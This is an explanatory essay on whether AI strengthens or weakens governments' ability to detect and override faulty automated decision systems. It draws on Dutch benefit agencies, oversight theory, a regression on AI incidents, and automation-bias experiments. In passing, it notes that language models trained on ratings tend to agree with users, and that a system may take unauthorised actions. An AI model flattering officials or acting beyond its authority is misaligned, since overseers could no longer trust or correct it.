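# Whether AI strengthens or weakens state institutions and their power to detect and override faulty machines

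## What it means for a state to detect and override a machine

Governments use software to pay benefits, assess taxes, issue fines, look for fraud, screen families, defend airspace and choose military targets. Automated decision-making is the use of software, from fixed rules to machine learning and language models, to make an official decision or prepare one for an official to sign. Supporters point to what it lets a state do. Critics doubt that officials can still tell when such a system is going wrong, or stop it if they can tell. Both claims can be true of the same agency at the same time, because they concern different abilities.

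A system misbehaves when its outputs or actions depart from the law, its instructions or the facts. The cause may be bad data, bad design or an unauthorised action by the system itself. The state detects the fault when someone with standing to act learns of it. A claimant may notice the wrong income on a letter, but the state has detected the error only once an official, a judge or an auditor also knows. The state overrides the system when a person or body reverses its output in one case or suspends the system altogether. An agency can reverse many decisions on appeal while continuing to use the faulty rule that produced them.

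### Two capacities that can part ways

State capacity is a government's ability to achieve its policy goals (Pahlka 2024, *AI meets the cascade of rigidity*). The Broadstreet blog post *State Capacity in Historical Political Economy* credits a similar definition to the sociologist Michael Mann. *Hanson & Sigman's State Capacity Index* (2020) divides state capacity into extractive capacity (raising revenue), coercive capacity (enforcing order) and administrative capacity (running policies and services). It estimates state capacity statistically from indicators of all three, because nobody can observe it directly.

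Oversight capacity is the part of state capacity that involves checking systems and officials, finding faults and correcting them. It can decline even as an agency's administrative output rises. For example, an agency that replaces most of its caseworkers with software may pay more claims, faster, but lose the people who knew what a wrong claim looks like. This loss of skill is called deskilling. People who no longer do a task gradually lose the ability to do it, and therefore to check it.

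*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) separates oversight capacity from oversight demand, which is how much checking the work needs. It calls the difference between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved the oversight gap. The paper is about AI companies that automate their own research, so its application to government is by analogy. Automation can widen the gap because machines produce more work per hour to review, and the organisation employs fewer people with the hands-on knowledge to review it. It can also narrow the gap, because software may make fewer errors than people, leaves logs that are easier to audit than a clerk's memory, and frees staff time for checking. The OECD's *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey* lists stronger oversight among the gains that governments can expect from AI, and gives real-time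 monitoring as an example. Chan and colleagues add that an organisation may have the capacity for oversight, in people and tools, and still skip the checks to save money.

More checking does not always increase oversight capacity. Pahlka describes how US agencies apply the Federal Information Security Management Act, which lets software teams choose the relevant security controls from a list of about 300. But cautious superiors, she writes, make teams implement all of them, which adds months or years and takes time away from testing, so security gets worse. Her evidence is practitioners' experience rather than measurement. Still, her account is a good reason to judge oversight by the faults people find and correct, and to put little weight on the number of safeguards on paper.

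### From the counter to the system designer

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) is the standard account of how officials stopped seeing individual cases. It follows two Dutch agencies through three stages. At the "street-level" stage, officials met citizens and judged each case. At the "screen-level" stage, they worked through a computer. At the "system-level" stage, software made the decisions and the important staff were its designers.

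At the student-grants office, officials once knew their applicants, telephoned them, and estimated the income of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts. They also gave girls smaller grants on the grounds that girls could sew their own clothes, and the head of the department refused a student he had seen arrive by car. The office began using computers in the mid-1960s. By the early 1980s officials could only accept or reject the decision on the screen, and in practice they accepted it. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in forms and the computer decided and printed the result. A person assessed the application only if the student lodged a formal objection. Ten years later the agency began another reorganisation, in which students increasingly entered their own data and the number of typists began to fall.

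Before 1990, a police officer, a prosecutor and a judge could each consider why a driver had been speeding. Afterwards, a camera photographed the number plate and a central collection agency sent the fine, and nobody looked at the case unless the driver appealed. Prosecutors had been able to reduce a fine if a road sign was missing, but the new law did not allow this, so the legislature as well as the software took away the power to override.

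Automation benefited citizens by making decisions less dependent on what an official happened to notice, such as who came by car. Bovens and Zouridis cite research in comparable agencies that found better legal quality where expert systems fully supported a decision, and the most errors where the systems gave only partial support and officials relied on them too heavily. The two therefore suggest that the screen-level arrangement may be the worst of the three. If so, keeping an official at the screen may not be the cautious choice it is commonly assumed to be.

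Discretion moved from caseworkers to the people who turn statutes into code. The designers of the student-finance system had to decide how the travel-expense rules worked, and an administrative court later rejected their interpretation. A designer who misreads a rule wrongs everyone it applies to, not just one caseworker's clients.

*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that software decided 77% of Dutch child-benefit cases in 2014 and about 90% of the 11 million yearly tax returns. The software referred the remaining cases to officials because they had a foreign element or a suspicion of fraud. Even a skilled and conscientious official may therefore not see errors in the cases that the software decided itself. The paper's argument covers only large offices that process standard decisions, and the systems it studied ran on fixed rules, with no machine learning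 in the decision itself.

### One benefit decision from record to suspension

Suppose a parent claims a child benefit. The decision passes through a series of steps, and to detect and override a faulty machine at each one, the state needs some mix of information, skill, time, authority and a fallback that still works.

An automated decision begins with a record, which usually comes from outside the agency that makes the decision. In the Dutch case, the municipality registers a birth and passes the data to the benefits agency, which prepares the application. Zouridis and colleagues found that agencies mostly took in such data without checking its substance and relied on citizens to report mistakes. Someone has to see the record and know who supplied it to find a fault at this stage, and correcting the fault takes authority over the source and software that accepts the correction. In the systems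 Zouridis and colleagues studied, staff could not delete the code for a decision that the agency had withdrawn and could only attach a note that it was wrong.

The model then turns the record into a result using fixed rules or statistical patterns. Few people have the skill to check this step, because it requires understanding both the statute and the program. In both Dutch agencies, even IT experts found the rules almost impossible to trace because the programs had been added to over many years. Opacity therefore predates machine learning, though learned models make it worse. The OECD notes that even specialists find it hard to explain how a deep-learning system arrives at a given output.

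The official receives a recommendation in the form of a score, a flag or a draft decision. If it comes without the underlying facts, the official can only agree with it or guess. The verification gap is the difference between what an official formally decides and what that official can check independently. It can be wide even where the official's signature is required.

Time pressure makes it harder for officials to detect a machine's errors. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops were small and included no civil servants, but officials with large caseloads have similarly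 little time for each case. Officials may also be reluctant to use their authority to override a system. The OECD observes that an official who departs from the system's advice and turns out to be wrong looks doubly responsible. Some government systems also require a written justification for departing from the advice. The override rate, the share of outputs that officials change or reject, is therefore hard to interpret, because a low rate may reflect either a good system or officials who have stopped checking.

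Once the agency sends a notice, much of the work of detecting errors falls to the citizen. A useful notice states the data and the rule behind the decision so that the citizen can compare them with her own circumstances. Dutch child benefit changes when a child turns 6 and again at 12, but parents received the decision behind the change only if they asked for it.

On appeal, a person reviews the file, often for the first time in a system-level agency. That person needs time to hear the claimant and authority to weigh facts that the software has no field for. Bovens and Zouridis proposed hardship clauses for this purpose. Appeals are a limited way to detect errors, because they come only from people who noticed the error and had the energy to fight it. Each appeal also settles only one case unless somebody compares it with others.

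An audit examines the system itself. The auditor needs access to the code, the logs and a sample of cases that includes some nobody flagged or appealed. Bovens and Zouridis wanted parliament to review how agencies translate law into software, an audit office or separate authority to supervise the systems, and agencies to publish their decision trees.

The last step is to suspend the machine. Ministers and senior managers formally keep this power, but to use it they need staff who can still decide claims, forms for those staff to work from, and a way to keep paying people in the meantime. Where one agency relies on another's data, a halt at the first can also stop work at the second. Engineers use the term "safe state" for a condition to which a failing machine can return without doing harm. A train can reach one by stopping, but stopping a benefits system may itself cause harm. Langer, Dachselt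 and colleagues list the meaning of a safe state among the open problems for systems that do not work in real time in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar.

### In the loop and on the loop

In such a chain, a human is "in the loop" if they must approve each output before it takes effect, and "on the loop" if the system acts by itself while they watch and can intervene. The Dutch grants official of the early 1980s was in the loop. A supervisor who remotely watches a fleet of driverless vehicles, a case Langer and colleagues discuss, is on the loop, because the vehicles pass difficult situations to the supervisor but handle time-critical ones themselves. The Dutch speeding fine fits neither description, because a person examined the case only after the driver had contested the fine.

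These phrases give a position and leave open whether the person in it can do anything. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person oversees a system effectively only under four conditions:

- causal power, meaning that the person can actually change the system or its effects;
- epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and know what would avert it;
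- self-control, which includes being able to stay attentive through a dull shift;
- fitting intentions, meaning that the person wants to avert the risk.

Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's objections by default. They also hold that the first three conditions are together sufficient for moral responsibility. An agency that gives an official a button and 15 seconds has thus weakened its own grounds for blaming that official. Their analysis is conceptual, not experimental, and assumes that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They accept that other purposes would allow other definitions.

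Approving every output requires enough staff to review each decision, so staffing must grow with the number of decisions. Under supervision, it grows with the number of alarms instead, but supervision depends on the alarms going off in the right cases.

### The same reviewers, four times the decisions

A hypothetical agency illustrates what happens when the number of decisions grows but the number of reviewers stays the same. It makes 10,000 decisions a month, and 3% of them, or 300, are wrong. Its reviewers have 600 hours a month and a full check takes 18 minutes, so they can check 2,000 randomly chosen cases. Those cases contain 60 errors, and the reviewers catch 60% of them, or 36. The agency therefore issues 264 of the 300 wrong decisions.

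The agency then automates. It now makes 40,000 decisions a month, of which 1.5% are wrong. That is half the old error rate, but it amounts to 600 errors a month. The same staff check 2,000 cases, now a twentieth of the total. In a third version, software directs the 2,000 checks to suspicious cases, which contain half of all the errors.

| | Before automation | After, random checks | After, steered checks |
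|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions a month | 10,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Wrong before review | 300 | 600 | 600 |
| Errors among the 2,000 checked | 60 | 30 | 300 |
| Errors caught | 36 | 18 | 180 |
| Wrong decisions left | 264 | 582 | 420 |
| Left, as a share of decisions | 2.64% | 1.46% | 1.05% |

If an agency makes *N* decisions with error rate *e*, its checks cover a share *s* of the errors, and reviewers catch a share *d* of those, then *N* × *e* × (1 − *d* × *s*) errors remain. Automation has halved *e* and quadrupled *N*.

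A minister defending the system can point out that the rate of uncaught error has fallen by more than half, and that with steered checks the agency now makes 39,580 correct decisions a month, up from 9,736. Critics can reply, also accurately, that it wrongs 420 people a month, up from 264. Whether the change is an improvement depends largely on who the additional 30,000 people are. If they would otherwise have waited months for a payment, most of them are better off. But if they are the subjects of fraud inquiries that nobody would have opened by hand, the additional wrong decisions are a new harm.

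Reviewers making random checks would need about 11,200 hours a month, instead of 600, to hold the number of people wronged at 264. The number would also stay at 264 if the software's error rate fell to about 0.68%, or if the steering brought 93% of all errors into the 2,000 checks.

The example assumes that reviewers still catch 60% of the errors in front of them, but automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system even when available evidence contradicts it, may lower that figure. Steering also means that the agency learns little about errors in the cases it no longer opens. If it set aside 200 checks for a random sample, that sample would contain about three errors and the reviewers would find about two, too few to tell whether the system is getting worse.

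Software errors often share a cause, however, while the example treats each one as separate. If one misread rule produced all 600 errors, the 18 that reviewers caught could be enough to identify it, and a single correction would fix every later case. No agency can correct a hundred caseworkers that quickly. But someone has to compare the 18 cases, trace them to the rule and have the power to change it, and the Dutch agencies struggled mainly with the tracing.

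Any AI system a state uses raises four questions that need separate answers. Does the system help the state make more decisions, pay out more money or counter more threats? After the first wrong output, does someone with the power to act learn of the fault sooner? Does someone have the authority, the evidence and a working way to shut the system down? And while it is being repaired, can the state do the work without it, using people who still know how?

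## Arguments that AI strengthens the state, and arguments that it weakens it

People who expect AI to strengthen the state argue mostly that it will help government do more and make government easier for others to check. The main argument that AI will weaken the state is that people may no longer understand the work once a machine does it. Few of these arguments rest on measurement, so most depend on whether their premises are true.

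### A government slowed by its own rules

Pahlka argues for AI as part of a broader criticism of American government. She says that the public needs and expects more from government than it once did, that agencies have fallen behind because they meet every new risk with more rules, and that the problems ahead are too large and complex to manage without AI. She concludes that governments will have to use AI, and that their success will depend far more on the competence of their staff than on their rules for it.

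She calls the mechanism the cascade of rigidity. A legislature passes a flexible law, and every department, agency and office below it issues its own guidance, each more specific than the last. Even a simple website needs approval from several layers of managers, most of whom lack the expertise to judge it. Any of them can stop it, and refusing is less risky for them than approving. The same caution affects hiring. In 2017 a Pentagon technology team held a contest to find flaws in its software, and a security researcher named Jack Cable beat 600 others. When he applied for a job there, a human-resources official rejected him because the programming tools on his résumé did not match the wording of the job description. He got the job only after senior officials intervened several times.

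Pahlka feared the same fate for the safeguards in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which included public consultation, equity studies, appeals and a right to opt out. The US Postal Service, for example, has used machines to read handwritten addresses since the 1960s. Read literally, the order seemed to let people opt out of having a machine read their envelopes, and switching the machines off until the Postal Service complied would have crippled mail delivery.

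Her complaint about rules is well observed, but her argument linking slow government to AI is weaker. She contrasts the Internal Revenue Service's pilot tax-filing tool, which 90% of surveyed users rated excellent or above average, with the Education Department's botched student-aid form, where staff lost track of 70,000 emails containing parents' proof of income. She credits the difference to the tax agency's in-house development team. As far as she knows, neither project used AI, so the comparison supports her point about competence but does not settle her point about AI.

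An accurate AI system can also fail to improve the agency that uses it. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, cite a field evaluation of software that detects tax fraud. The model correctly identified fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. But the tax department acted late and inconsistently because it had no settled process for following up on flagged firms.

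Pahlka's account of California's employment department, where she worked during the unemployment-benefit crisis of 2020, would support her opponents' argument equally well. None of the department's 5,000 staff understood how its computer systems worked together, and it had already spent eleven years trying to buy a replacement. Such a department has little chance of being able to tell whether an AI supplier's product works.

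Federal policy has since shifted towards adoption. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) reports that the White House told agencies in April 2025 to accelerate their use of AI, and that the latest inventory lists 3,611 uses, 445 of them "high-impact". Over the same period the government has been cutting its expert workforce. If Pahlka is right about competence, this combination should disappoint its sponsors, because agencies are acquiring tools while losing people who could judge them. The inventory cannot show whether she is right, because it lists uses and does not measure results, such as whether anyone received a correct payment sooner.

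### Cheaper scrutiny for courts and legislatures

Caputo, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, argues that AI can strengthen both government agencies and those who oversee them. In his view, governments need expert agencies to deal with complex technology, but the more expert an agency becomes, the harder its decisions are for judges, legislators and the public to follow. Courts have coped by checking procedure, such as whether the agency kept a record and gave reasons. This preserved legality, but the procedures accumulated until they too became hard to follow. Caputo concludes that if AI makes complex decisions easy to understand, government can become more capable without becoming less accountable.

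Caputo calls the old dilemma the "capability-accountability trap". Overseers can escape it only through what he calls scrutability, the ability to follow the reasons for a decision and identify who is responsible for it. For example, the US government recently took three years to change one number, its limit on fine-particle pollution. It processed 700,000 comments and produced a 200-page preamble, although the statute asks for a concise statement. During the Supreme Court's deliberations on an earlier emissions dispute, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted that when he got confused enough, he sided with the agency.

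With AI, a judge could find out which assumptions the new limit depends on and which comments challenged them, and a congressional committee could do the same without hiring its own chemists. Caputo proposes three legal rules to go with the technology:

- Agencies would keep a dossier on each AI system they use, recording its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions.
- If an update to a model amounted to amending the rule it applies, the agency would have to go through the procedure for changing a rule.
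- Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy.

One audit can cover many decisions, so the work of oversight need not grow in proportion to the number of decisions. That would help the hypothetical agency described earlier, whose reviewers faced four times as many decisions.

The weak point is that a judge may rely on an AI summary of the record, just as the agency's officials may have done. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) cites a 2024 study of leading AI legal research tools that found hallucinations, meaning invented or unsupported content, at rates of roughly 17–33%. Current tools may do better. But while a judge can look up an invented citation, nothing in the summary would show that the software had left out an objection.

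Litigation partly remedies this, because the losing side has a strong incentive to point out what the summary omitted. An oil company or an environmental group can pay lawyers to do that, but a parent disputing a benefit decision usually can't. Caputo's argument is therefore strongest for major regulations with well-funded opponents on both sides. For mass decisions about individuals, it depends almost entirely on the audits, and therefore on whether the state still employs, or can hire, people able to carry them out.

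### Keeping pace with the people the state regulates

A more defensive argument is that agencies must adopt AI because companies, litigants and criminals are adopting it. A state's power over them depends on its capacity relative to theirs, so agencies that don't adopt AI lose power even if their own performance stays the same. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, present this only as something that "may" follow, and credit the claim to Bullock and colleagues.

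The argument is most convincing where the problem is volume. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, describes a "congested bureaucracy" in which an agency receives more AI-written submissions than it can read. An office that reads everything by hand will fall behind. Even if every submission is genuine and lawful, and the agency has confirmed every sender's identity, it still loses information, because length and polish used to indicate that someone cared enough to spend an evening writing.

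But the office could instead read a random sample, limit the length of submissions or hold hearings. If it uses software to read the machine-written submissions, it clears the backlog, but its officials may no longer know what the public asked for. The need to keep pace also depends on the task. Counting and sorting require speed, but faster software does not provide the expertise needed to inspect a bank's credit model.

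Even if every premise holds, an agency that matches the people it regulates has only kept its relative position rather than grown stronger. It may also have taken on new dependencies. Schmitz and Bryson warn that a provider can go bankrupt or lose interest in a product that a government has come to rely on.

### Institutions that run on people

Two law professors at Boston University reject the idea that the outcome depends on how carefully a state uses the technology. Hartzog and Silbey (2026), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, define an institution as the shared norms and values of a field such as law or medicine. It lasts because people inside and outside it believe in its purpose, and it adapts because those inside argue with one another and pass on what they learn. They then make three claims about AI:

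- People hand over tasks that require skill, and the skill fades while the machine's fluent output gives an illusion of accuracy.
- Automating a choice removes the moments of reflection and conflict at which an institution might have changed course.
- Dealing with machines replaces dealing with colleagues and citizens, and so removes the contact through which people come to share a purpose.

They conclude that AI used as its makers intended will wear institutions down, and call it "a death sentence". The AI they criticize includes language models, facial recognition and automated content moderation.

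*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) suggests why an organisation might not notice the decline. Plausible AI output makes it look as though the machine has replaced the lost staff's ability, which the paper calls masking. The savings appear at once, while the damage appears later as several kinds of debt, including lost skills and software that nobody can maintain. A ministry that tracks only its output would see good figures throughout. Lovén (2026) argues in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* that once competent-looking judgement costs almost nothing, the scarce things are verified information, authentic provenance, legitimacy and a community's tolerance for handing its thinking to machines. Courts and licensing bodies exist to produce judgements that people accept, so they now compete with software that produces something similar for almost nothing.

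Hartzog and Silbey's argument is weakest where it infers what institutions will do from what AI makes easy. An agency can require its officials to form a view before they see the machine's, or keep some cases for people to decide. Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, praises their paper highly but thinks its criticism applies to current approaches to AI, not to every possible one. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* likewise accepts that AI can complement human work in limited, well-governed settings.

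The argument should also describe fairly what came before. Personal contact gave officials at the Dutch student-grants office information that no form contained, but it did not make them accountable for how they used it. For example, they gave girls smaller grants.

Schmitz and Bryson rebut this argument most directly. They use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility is lost between people and machines, and they argue that such sinks result from design decisions by the institution and its suppliers. An agency can avoid them by keeping clear lines of human accountability, making sure that staff who use AI can check that it works, and keeping AI out of tasks where it would damage the agency's legitimacy or long-term stability.

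Hartzog and Silbey's best reply is that agencies choose designs under pressure. An agency that buys AI to save on staff has little reason to pay for people to verify it, and Chan and colleagues observed the same of organisations that skip checks they could afford. Schmitz and Bryson concede part of this, saying that AI may reduce the variety of judgement among officials unless the agency values that variety and keeps enough staff to absorb crises and turnover. The remaining disagreement is about whether governments will pay for those staff once the software appears to make them unnecessary, which the software's design does not determine.

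### A state that needs fewer people

Citizens could lose control of their government even if it designed its systems well and every one of them worked as intended. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) raises this concern, which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues summarise as an erosion of people's collective agency through step-by-step automation of the economy, culture and government.

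Applied to the state, the argument is that people have leverage because governments need them to earn taxable incomes, staff offices and carry out orders. AI can increasingly replace their labour, thinking and participation. As it does so in several areas at once, their refusal to cooperate harms the government less, so they lose influence without any change to their legal rights. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call this process power concentration and add that it does not require full automation.

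Officials matter here as much as voters do. Schmitz and Bryson draw on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who argues that a public service is stable partly because its officials have different moral outlooks. One official applies the rules strictly, another notices hardship, and a third reports a superior who breaks the law. An official who questions an unlawful instruction is an informal means of override. Schmitz and Bryson warn that if a government replaces many such people with software that has a single disposition, the bureaucracy may become less able to resist extreme policies, including lawful ones.

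The argument assumes that governments stay accountable mainly because they depend on people. Courts, elections and constitutions also constrain governments, and these remain when a tax office needs fewer clerks. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that a court order binds a government only while enough people would refuse to help the government disobey it. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how much of a court's power depends on people's willingness to refuse. The cuts to the US federal workforce are poor evidence either way, because they followed from executive orders about the size and control of government and do not show that AI had made the staff dispensable.

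AI may also give citizens more leverage, at least for a time. A claimant who cannot afford a lawyer can use a language model to write an appeal that cites the right rule. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that the falling costs behind their seven risks may also make new kinds of institution possible. Citizens' leverage depends largely on whether agencies change their decisions in response to such appeals or treat them as more backlog.

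### Power passes to whoever prepares the file

Niu writes about leaders who lose control of their own administration. A Chinese emperor had the final say on everything but could not read every report from so large a territory, so he depended on the people who handled the documents. Niu uses three episodes to show how such people gained power.

At the Qin court, the chancellor Zhao Gao presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse. Some officials agreed and some kept silent. Zhao later prosecuted those who had said it was a deer, so everyone learned that contradicting him was dangerous. Under the Tang dynasty, eunuchs who carried messages for the emperor came to decide which reports he saw first, so a report of famine could reach him too late to affect his decision to approve a military campaign. Under the Ming, secretaries attached a draft reply to each document. Only the emperor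 could approve it, in vermilion ink, but rejecting it meant working out an answer himself, so he usually approved.

Niu finds a counterpart to each in modern AI. Developers train language models on human ratings, and because raters like agreeable answers, the models tend to agree with the user. Retrieval software ranks documents by their mathematical similarity to the question and passes only the top few to the model. The model then writes a fluent draft. The comparison with the Ming secretaries is close, but the one with Zhao Gao is the loosest of the three, because he silenced people who knew the truth, whereas an agreeable model leaves an official's colleagues free to object.

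The argument is that officials have little time, and approving a draft takes a moment, while checking it properly means repeating much of the work. Approval therefore becomes routine. Whoever selects the documents and writes the draft then largely determines the result, though the official keeps the formal authority and takes the blame.

Niu calls this condition the verification gap, and the official in the benefit example faced the same problem. For example, an official might have to sign 20 decisions in an eight-hour day. If reading each draft takes 10 minutes, she has 280 minutes left. Rebuilding a case from the original records takes 90 minutes, so she can do it for three cases and must take the other 17 on trust. More time would let her rebuild more cases, but it would not help with documents that the software never retrieved, unless she knew that they existed and where to look.

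### Inspection and complaint

The verification gap matters less if someone else catches the errors. Niu uses a distinction that the political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz drew in a 1984 article on oversight by the US Congress. In "police patrol" oversight, which is costly, the overseer inspects an agency's work whether or not anyone has complained. In "fire alarm" oversight, the overseer waits for outsiders to report a problem. An audit of randomly chosen benefit cases is a patrol, while an appeal by a claimant or a newspaper investigation is an alarm.

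Alarms take overseers little work because the people affected look for the errors. But like appeals, they depend on people noticing an error and contesting it. Niu argues that AI makes this less likely. A smooth, confident administration can settle or deflect complaints one at a time, so the minister and the public never hear of the pattern. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, automated debt notices left welfare recipients to prove they owed nothing.

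Supporters of AI can reasonably reply that imperial secretaries kept no list of the reports they delayed, but a government can require software to keep one. Niu's main remedy relies on this. For each important decision, the system would record which documents it retrieved but left out, with a standard reason such as age, length or the wrong jurisdiction, and an auditor could check whether it regularly excluded one kind of evidence. In principle, this would make software easier to inspect than the clerks it replaced. Someone would still have to read the records, which would require patrols and the staff to carry them out.

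Niu would also make officials pause and look at the evidence before they approve a high-stakes draft, let a unit independent of the developers block a release, and require a written counter-argument to each draft. Niu accepts that these steps slow the work. Pahlka would probably expect another cascade, in which managers apply the pause to every routine letter. Either could be right, depending on whether an agency can confine the pause to decisions where a mistake does serious harm.

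### Ten democracies and 80 country-years

Niu also tests part of the theory with data. If digital administration keeps failures out of public view, a country should have fewer publicly recorded AI failures as its public services become more digital. The data cover ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. Niu pairs each year's failures with explanatory figures from the year before, which leaves eight usable years per country, or 80 country-years.

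The data on failures come from the AI Incident Database, which compiles incidents from press reports and other public sources. Niu records whether the database lists any incident for each country in each year. Niu measures digitization with the United Nations' Online Service Index, which rates the scope and sophistication of a government's online services. The models compare each country with itself over time, so fixed differences between countries cannot explain the result. They also account for a steady trend across the years.

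| Outcome | Coefficient on online services | Standard error | Country-years | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any recorded incident, linear model | −1.004 | 0.498 | 80 | 10 |
| Any recorded incident, logit model | −6.337 | 3.190 | 48 | 6 |
| Rate of incidents per million people (log) | −0.018 | 0.124 | 80 | 10 |

In the linear model, a 0.1 rise in the index, which runs from 0 to 1, is associated with a chance of a recorded incident about 10 percentage points lower. The result is statistically significant only at the loose threshold of p < 0.10. With ten countries, the 95% confidence interval for the coefficient runs from about −2.13 to +0.12, so the same rise could go with a chance anywhere from about 21 points lower to one point higher.

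The logit model's result passes the stricter threshold of p below 0.05 and implies that a rise of 0.1 cuts the odds of a recorded incident by about 47%. But the model can use only countries whose record changed during the period, so the estimate is based on six of the ten. The other four had an incident in every year or in none.

The incident rate shows no clear link to digitization. Niu takes this as a sign that digital administration affects whether failures become visible at all, but not how many there are once they do. Niu describes the model of the incident rate as covering only country-years with a recorded incident, yet reports all 80 country-years for it, including some with none. This makes the contrast between the two results harder to interpret.

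The UN publishes its index every two years, so the eight annual values for each country contain only about four separate readings, and the 80 observations provide less information than 80 independent ones would. The database also covers all kinds of AI incidents, including those at private companies, which a ministry could do little to hide through its online services. Press attention to AI also changed over these years, and a straight-line trend may not capture how it changed in each country.

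Even a firm association would leave the main question open, because a failure enters the database only if it happens and then becomes public. If a country has 100 failures a year, each with a 1% chance of becoming public, the chance that the database lists at least one is about 63%. That chance falls to about 39% if better administration halves the number of failures. It also falls to about 39% if the administration instead gets better at hiding failures, so that each has a 0.5% chance of becoming public. The two cases look the same in the database, although the country is safer only in the first.

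A larger sample of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the fall but would not show its cause. It could help indirectly by allowing a comparison between countries with strong independent auditors and countries without them, for which ten countries are too few. Separating the two explanations directly requires a count of failures that does not depend on publicity.

Niu concedes much of this, writing that the data cannot rule out that high-capacity states are simply safer, and presents the test as a check on whether the theory is plausible. But Niu also argues that history favours the explanation that these states' failures go unnoticed, citing Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. In both cases, a highly digital state harmed people for years before the public noticed. However, Niu chose these cases because they were failures, and two failures cannot show how often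 a state with few reported failures has undetected ones.

### When the strong state is the danger

Unlike most of the arguments so far, Bullock and colleagues do not assume that a capable state is worth having. They borrow the idea of a "narrow corridor" from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that freedom survives only where the state and society keep each other in check. A state that becomes too strong turns into a "despotic Leviathan", and one that becomes too weak to govern is an "absent Leviathan".

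They apply this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Such a system would let a government watch and control people at a scale that no human workforce could manage. It would also let companies and other groups do things that only states could do before, which might leave governments with little authority. Free societies depend on the balance, so AGI could end them by making the state either too strong or too weak.

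Even a government that nobody outside it can overrule could pass every test of strength that Pahlka proposes. It might deliver services quickly, detect faults in its software within hours and override any machine at will. The state's ability to oversee its machines therefore protects citizens only if courts, legislatures and the press can also use it against the state. Those who want governments to adopt AI can reply that holding back is also dangerous, since a state that falls far behind private groups moves toward the other side of the corridor, where the state is too weak.

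The framework may explain too much. Unless someone says in advance how to measure a country's position in the corridor, a stronger state and a weaker state can each count as confirmation. The argument also concerns only AI that meets a very demanding definition. For present systems, it is useful mainly for distinguishing whether a government can control its machines from whether anyone can control the government, two questions that are easy to confuse.

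### Predictions that evidence could test

Niu and the optimists disagree about what a fall in complaints means. Random audits are a practical way to test this. As complaints decline, the audited error rate should also fall if AI is improving an agency's decisions, but stay the same if AI is only making errors less likely to draw complaints. To distinguish an error rate of 3% from one of 1.5% with reasonable confidence, auditors would need roughly 1,500 random cases from before the change and 1,500 from after. At 18 minutes a case, the figure used earlier for the hypothetical agency, that is about 450 hours of work for each period. The auditors would have to work from the original records, because a summary written by the system under test could leave things out without their noticing.

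Researchers could test Caputo's claim by planting errors in real agency records, removing evidence from them, and asking judges' clerks or legislative staff to review them with and without AI. Caputo should expect the AI group to find more of the faults in the same time. Niu should expect that group to do well on the faults the software flags but badly on those it leaves out.

Hartzog and Silbey predict that expertise will fade wherever people use AI as its makers intended, while Schmitz and Bryson expect good design to prevent this. An agency could test this by regularly switching the system off for a day and measuring how accurately its staff decide cases without it. One test would not be enough, since the staff may never have been good at the task. If accuracy fell over several years in agencies with strong verification rules, that would count against Schmitz and Bryson. If it stayed stable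 there, that would count against Hartzog and Silbey.

Pahlka's view implies that two agencies under the same rules will get very different results from AI if only one has capable technical staff. Researchers could test this by comparing such pairs, as long as they counted errors found and corrected as well as claims processed.

The claims about citizens' leverage and the narrow corridor are the hardest to test, because the harm they predict may become clear only when a government tries something that its people or officials would once have refused to accept. Researchers could look for earlier signs by tracking how often people win challenges to automated decisions, whether the agency then changes the rule for everyone else, and how often officials report unlawful instructions. If these figures hold steady while governments automate heavily, the fear of disempowerment will be somewhat less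 justified. If they fall while services improve, the state will have gained capacity while its citizens lost leverage over it.

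## Experiments on whether people catch a machine's mistakes

An agency seldom knows which of its system's outputs are wrong, so it can't measure what share of the errors its staff catch. In an experiment, researchers can supply wrong outputs themselves and count how many people follow them. Much of this work has tested members of the public, doctors and nurses rather than officials.

### Trusting too much and too little

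People with automation bias either never look at the evidence that contradicts the machine, or see it and defer to the machine anyway. A caseworker might refuse a benefit without opening the claimant's payslips. Or she might read them, notice that they contradict the software, and still refuse because she assumes the software is more reliable than she is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives matching causes, saying that users overlook signs of an error or consider the system's judgement better than their own. Extra time helps a caseworker who did not read the payslips, but may not help one who read them and still deferred to the software.

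*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises a common way of sorting the resulting mistakes. In an error of commission, someone acts on wrong advice, for example by accusing an honest family that fraud software has flagged. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem because the software did not flag it.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes early experiments in which people discounted an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it make a mistake, even though the algorithm outperformed the human alternative. People can also follow a system's advice more readily when it fits their own beliefs or stereotypes, which is called selective adherence.

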